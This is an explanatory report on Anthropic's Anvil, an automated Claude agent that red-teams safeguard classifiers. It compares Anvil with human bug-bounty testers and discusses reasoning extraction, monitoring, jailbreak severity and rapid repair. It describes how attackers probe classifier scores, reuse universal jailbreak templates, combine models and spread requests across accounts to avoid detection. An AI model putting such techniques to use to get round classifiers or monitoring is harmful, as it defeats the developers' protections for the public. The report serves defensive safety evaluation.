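Anvil runs several independent Claude sessions in parallel, according to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese press report. Researchers can suggest initial strategies. Each session then adjusts its requests based on the target's replies.

An attacker trained by reinforcement learning keeps what it learns in its weights, but it learns little while its attacks keep failing. In Anvil, a Claude agent searches for attacks without any weight updates. It learns during a session by reading the replies and working out why an attempt failed, so even a refusal can help it plan the next request. It loses that knowledge when the session ends unless someone saves it.

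Anvil avoids one cause of mode collapse, because no training update makes a successful attack more common. Its attacks may still lack variety, since every session runs on Claude and may try the same things first. Improving the attacker is also easier, because a developer can switch to a stronger model instead of retraining. Anthropic found that Anvil generally succeeded more often when it ran on a more capable Claude.

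The attacking Claude needs its own safeguards turned off. When researchers turned them on, the safeguards blocked up to 97% of Anvil's sessions, and 85% of those blocks came at the first request.

Anvil's targets have protections beyond refusal training. Anthropic also runs classifiers, separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous uses of the model. In its account of the cybersecurity safeguards for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic lists access controls and offline monitoring as further layers. It says it set Fable 5's classifiers to block anything that doesn't look clearly safe, which stops more attacks but blocks more harmless requests.

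An attack therefore has to evade the classifiers, get the model to comply and still produce a useful answer. Developers can retrain a classifier without changing the model, so a repair doesn't risk the model's other abilities. But classifiers can also overfit to known attacks, and four of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke were filters of this kind.

### Anvil against the bug bounty

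Anthropic runs bug bounties, which pay outsiders for jailbreaks they report. In February 2026, it set a goal of building an internal method that could match hundreds of bounty participants combined, at least for jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons classifiers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives January 2027 as the target date and records that the company met the goal on October 6.

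The test paired each of eight bounty challenges about biological weapons with three generations of classifiers that Anthropic had used in its products, for 24 pairings in total. For each pairing, Anthropic compared Anvil's results with the best human bounty submissions from between April 20 and September 11. Anvil found a more severe jailbreak in 23 pairings and an equally severe one in the other. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) reports that Anvil took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties stayed open for weeks or months.

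In some pairings, the human results were easy to beat. In one bounty, people worked for 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a high-severity jailbreak for only one of the eight questions, plus weaker ones for three others. On the remaining four, almost any success would have beaten them. However, Anvil's jailbreaks produced significantly harmful information, so its success wasn't only due to weak human results. Its jailbreaks were also more severe on average than people's after the same number of requests, so the advantage didn't come only from trying more often.

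Anvil also did better at finding universal jailbreaks, templates that work on several questions with small changes. These matter more to a developer because attackers can reuse them and each one may reveal a general flaw in the classifier. Anthropic compared the two best templates from its latest bounty with three from Anvil, and Anvil's were more severe on average and in the worst case.

Some of Anvil's advantage may come from its tools, which let it probe the classifiers' scores, whereas outside users normally learn only whether a request got through. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that giving government testers direct access to classifier scores helped them find weaknesses faster. An outside attacker running a similar agent without the scores would probably need more requests.

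This advantage is reasonable in a test before release. Attackers can spend months on a released model, but its developer has only hours or days to test it beforehand. Extra information partly makes up for the shorter time.

### What people found and Anvil missed

A comparison of attack strategies suggests that Anvil can't replace human testers, despite its 23 wins. Researchers had Claude sort samples of attacks from Anvil and the human testers into 54 kinds of strategy.

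| Found by | Kinds of strategy | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| People and Anvil | 30 | – |
| People only | 18 | 0.38 |
| Anvil only | 6 | 0.65 |

People therefore used 48 of the 54 kinds of strategy, and Anvil used only 36. A developer who tested with Anvil alone would have missed the other 18, a third of the known strategies. Those 18 worked less well, but that may partly reflect how people carried them out. Anvil got a higher average score than people did on 21 of the 30 shared strategies. If researchers gave it the 18 it missed as starting points, it might score higher than people on those too.

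The overlap also gives a rough idea of how many strategies both sides missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. Applied here, the method gives

$$\frac{48\times 36}{30}\approx 58$$

kinds in total, or about four that nobody found. This is probably too low, because the method assumes that the two searches were independent. A strategy that people rarely think of may be hard for Claude to think of too, since Claude learned largely from what people have written. The samples may also have missed some strategies, and Claude could have divided the attacks into more or fewer kinds.

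### How much the safeguards added to an attack

The cybersecurity tests measure more directly how much work a safeguard creates for an attacker. The target had to complete a whole hacking task in a simulated environment without triggering the classifiers. Anvil got a protected version of Claude Opus 5 to complete most of the tasks, sending an average of about 2,800 messages per task on the hardest set, ExploitBench.

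Researchers then compared targets with and without the safeguards. Most tasks took 100 to 1,000 messages without them and 1,000 to 10,000 with them. At most, the safeguards made a task take 28 times as many messages. That is a considerable obstacle for a person typing by hand, but much less of one for a program that can send thousands of messages.

Outside experts had found similar safeguards much harder to break. In one cybersecurity test, two teams spent more than 225 hours and sent over 42,000 requests without finding a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. In tests of six tasks on four versions of the service, experts tried 22 of the 24 combinations and reported success on 11. Anvil succeeded on all 24, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours to reach its first success on each.

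Anthropic accepted only two of the experts' 11 successes. In the other nine, the experts had used a second model with weaker safeguards, or none, to write or run some of the attack code, and Anthropic required the protected model to carry out every step itself. That requirement is sensible for testing the safeguards, but a real attacker can combine models, so the experts' count of 11 may be a better guide to the danger.

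Anthropic also ran its best earlier automated attacker with a similar budget, and it completed 75 of 124 tasks, compared with 118 for Anvil. The earlier attacker could return to a previous point in a conversation, but it had no tools for probing classifier scores or exploring complex strategies. The safeguards therefore withstood it on at least 43 tasks only because its search was too weak.

### Three measures of the same updates

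Anthropic's most informative results concern attempts to extract Claude's hidden reasoning. Claude often reasons at length before it answers, and Anthropic doesn't show users the full reasoning. An outsider might want it, for example, to train another model to imitate Claude, a practice called distillation.

To test the classifiers that protect this reasoning, researchers gave Claude problems in mathematics, science and programming, then tried to make it reveal how it had solved them. They scored each leak for completeness and counted only those above a set threshold. As they improved the classifiers, they tested each version against a fixed set of attacks and against attacks that Anvil adapted to it. They also estimated how often extraction attempts succeeded in real customer traffic.

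| Measure | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed attacks missed by the classifiers | – | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Requests before half of Anvil's sessions succeeded | Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| Requests before half of Anvil's sessions succeeded | Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Extraction success in real traffic | Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| Extraction success in real traffic | Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

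The share of replayed attacks that got through fell by a factor of 79, but the number of requests Anvil needed to find a new attack against Opus 5.5 grew by a factor of only 3.4, to 9,003. For Fable 5.1, it grew by a factor of three. If the number for Opus 5.5 had grown by a factor of 79, it would have exceeded 200,000.

The replay test exaggerates the gain because its attacks can't change, whereas Anvil can abandon a blocked approach and try another. Suppose an attacker tries one approach after another, using ten requests on each. If a third of the approaches work, it needs 30 requests on average. An update then blocks two thirds of the working approaches, so a ninth of all approaches still work and the average rises to 90. If every attack in the replay set used one of the blocked approaches, none would succeed in the replay test.

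The threefold increase still reflects a real improvement. If the updates had only taught the classifiers to recognise the wording of old attacks, Anvil could have reworded them with little extra search. Instead, it needed much more, and the increase was similar for two models.

To save time, researchers ran the adaptive test from a library of 79 sessions, each combining one task with a strategy that had worked before, rather than searching from scratch. This shortened a test from about a day to three hours and ranked the classifier versions in the same order as the full search. But the updates may have protected best against those strategies. If an attacker could get through more easily with others, the true gain is less than threefold. On the other hand, an outsider would first have to discover strategies that Anvil already had. Running the full search from time to time would show whether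 the classifiers had become better at blocking the library's strategies than others.

### Reading the traffic figures

Real traffic is in principle the most relevant measure, because it shows what actual attackers achieve, but it is also the hardest to interpret. Anthropic says that it improved several other safeguards during the same period, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the classifiers. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that new methods had cut the amount of data distillers collected by about 90% to 99%. Some of those methods may also have affected the traffic figures.

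On Opus 5, real attackers' success rate fell by a little more than half, which is broadly in line with the extra work Anvil needed on the related Opus 5.5. On Fable 5.1, the rate fell to zero, although Anvil could still succeed with three times as many requests. The attackers may have been less skilled or persistent than Anvil, or the more capable ones may have moved to another model. Anthropic can also count only the attempts it recognises, so the figures would exclude any extraction it missed.

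So zero success in traffic means that the attackers Anthropic could see weren't getting through at the time, but the safeguard may still be breakable. A developer also needs to know whether it can be broken, and can't learn that from the traffic.

### The cost of finding the next failure

No safeguard in these tests stopped Anvil completely, so it makes more sense to measure each one by the requests, hours and expertise a particular attacker needs to find the safeguard's next failure.

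The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, has measured how many hours experts need to jailbreak a model. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), its testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined, though some took much longer to find than others. For biological misuse, they needed about 10 minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later, a roughly 40-fold increase.

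However, the hours experts need to break the safeguard don't show how well it withstands an automated attacker. In one test of the reasoning safeguards, experts worked for over 27 hours and sent about 102,200 requests before they found the first substantial leak. (That is about one request a second, so they were presumably using scripts too.) Anvil needed 435 requests to find one. After about 102,200 requests, it had found successful attacks on at least 38 of 76 tasks.

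The ratio of 235 to 1 is rough because it compares a single first success from each side, and either side could have been lucky. If successes arrive at random and at a constant rate, the 90% range for the true ratio is about 12 to 4,500. Even at 12 to 1, an estimate based on human effort would greatly overstate how long the safeguard would last against Anvil. The most severe leaks found by Anvil and by humans were about equally serious, so Anvil's advantage here was in speed and coverage.

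Stronger attacking models should need even less search to break a safeguard, so a safeguard can become less durable even if nobody changes it. A figure such as 9,003 requests depends on both the safeguard and the attacker, so developers should publish it with the name of the model that ran the search and the information that model had. They should repeat the measurement when a stronger model becomes available.

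For now, outsiders can't easily run Anvil on Claude because its safeguards block nearly all such sessions, so a model with weaker safeguards would be more useful to them. Anthropic warns that distillation lets other companies build models that approach the leading ones but lack equally strong safeguards. If so, extracting Claude's reasoning could indirectly help attackers break Claude's other safeguards.

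Monitoring can make a modest increase in requests more valuable. Suppose each request carries a 0.1% chance that the developer detects the attacker and closes the account. The chance of sending $n$ requests without being caught is

$$(1-0.001)^n$$

which is about 37% for 1,000 requests and 5% for 3,000. Tripling the work would therefore cut the attacker's chance of finishing by more than a factor of seven. The benefit is smaller against attackers with many accounts, who can continue the search from another one. Anthropic says that distillers often use networks of fraudulent accounts.

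The value of durability also depends on the attacker's aim. Someone training a copy of Claude needs a great deal of its reasoning, so increasing the search needed for each leak reduces how much they can collect. Someone seeking help with a weapon may need only a few good answers. Tripling the search needed for those answers may put off some people, but it does little to limit the harm if a determined person does the extra search.

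### How serious a jailbreak is

The number of requests also doesn't measure how useful the resulting jailbreak is to an attacker. One search may find a jailbreak that gives slightly indiscreet answers, while another finds one that gives expert help with an attack. Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale is meant to capture this difference for cybersecurity. It has five levels, from CJS-0 for a finding of no practical concern to CJS-4 for a critical one, and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it.

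The level comes from adding scores for four properties:

| Property | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have |
| Breadth | How many different tasks it works on |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain it |

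If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 regardless of its other properties. Otherwise, the total sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They might raise it when a narrow or unreliable jailbreak has produced one very dangerous result. This discretion is useful because two jailbreaks could have the same total even if one is easy to find but only moderately harmful and the other is rare but much more harmful.

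Anthropic measures capability gain against the tools available at the time. Its example is a hypothetical jailbreak that leads a model to discover Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, this jailbreak would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would be CJS-0.

As attackers get access to better agents, developers will also have to raise the discoverability scores of jailbreaks they have already rated. The draft gives a score of zero to a jailbreak that takes months of specialist work to find. But Anvil found jailbreaks in a day or two that were more severe than those people found in weeks, so very few jailbreaks may soon take months to find.

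### Repairing a safeguard after a few attacks

If attackers will eventually get past a safeguard, a developer can limit how long each jailbreak works. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Rapid Response*. After the developer notices a few examples of a new jailbreak, a language model writes many similar attacks, which the developer uses to update a defence. The defence that worked best was a classifier that checks the user's input.

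Given only one example of each jailbreak strategy, this classifier cut the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 240. For attacks that differed more from the examples, the factor was more than 15. The smaller reduction for less similar attacks is another sign of overfitting to known attacks, and a search run against the updated classifier could reduce the benefit further.

The value of a quick repair depends on how fast attackers can replace what they have lost. If finding a jailbreak takes $n$ hours and it works for $L$ hours before the developer blocks it, an attacker who keeps searching has a working jailbreak for a share

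$$\frac{L}{n+L}$$

of the time. Take the 27 hours that human experts needed for their first leak. If repairs take a week, the attacker has a working jailbreak 86% of the time. If repairs take a day, the share falls to 47%. But suppose an agent like Anvil cuts the search to three hours. With repairs taking a day, the share rises to 89%, and to bring it back to 47% the developer would have to finish each repair in less than three hours.

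This calculation assumes that every repair forces the attacker to start again. The attacker will need fewer requests than calculated if a small change to the old jailbreak gets past the new classifier, and more if the repair also blocks approaches that nobody has tried yet. A developer can use Anvil to find out which is happening by comparing how many requests a search needs when it starts from the blocked jailbreak and when it starts from scratch.

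Rapid response also can't begin until someone notices an attack, which may take a long time if the attacker sends few requests or keeps the method secret. A repair also can't take back harmful answers the attacker already has. Rapid response is therefore better suited to extraction of reasoning, where attackers need many successes, than to biological weapons, where one success could be enough.
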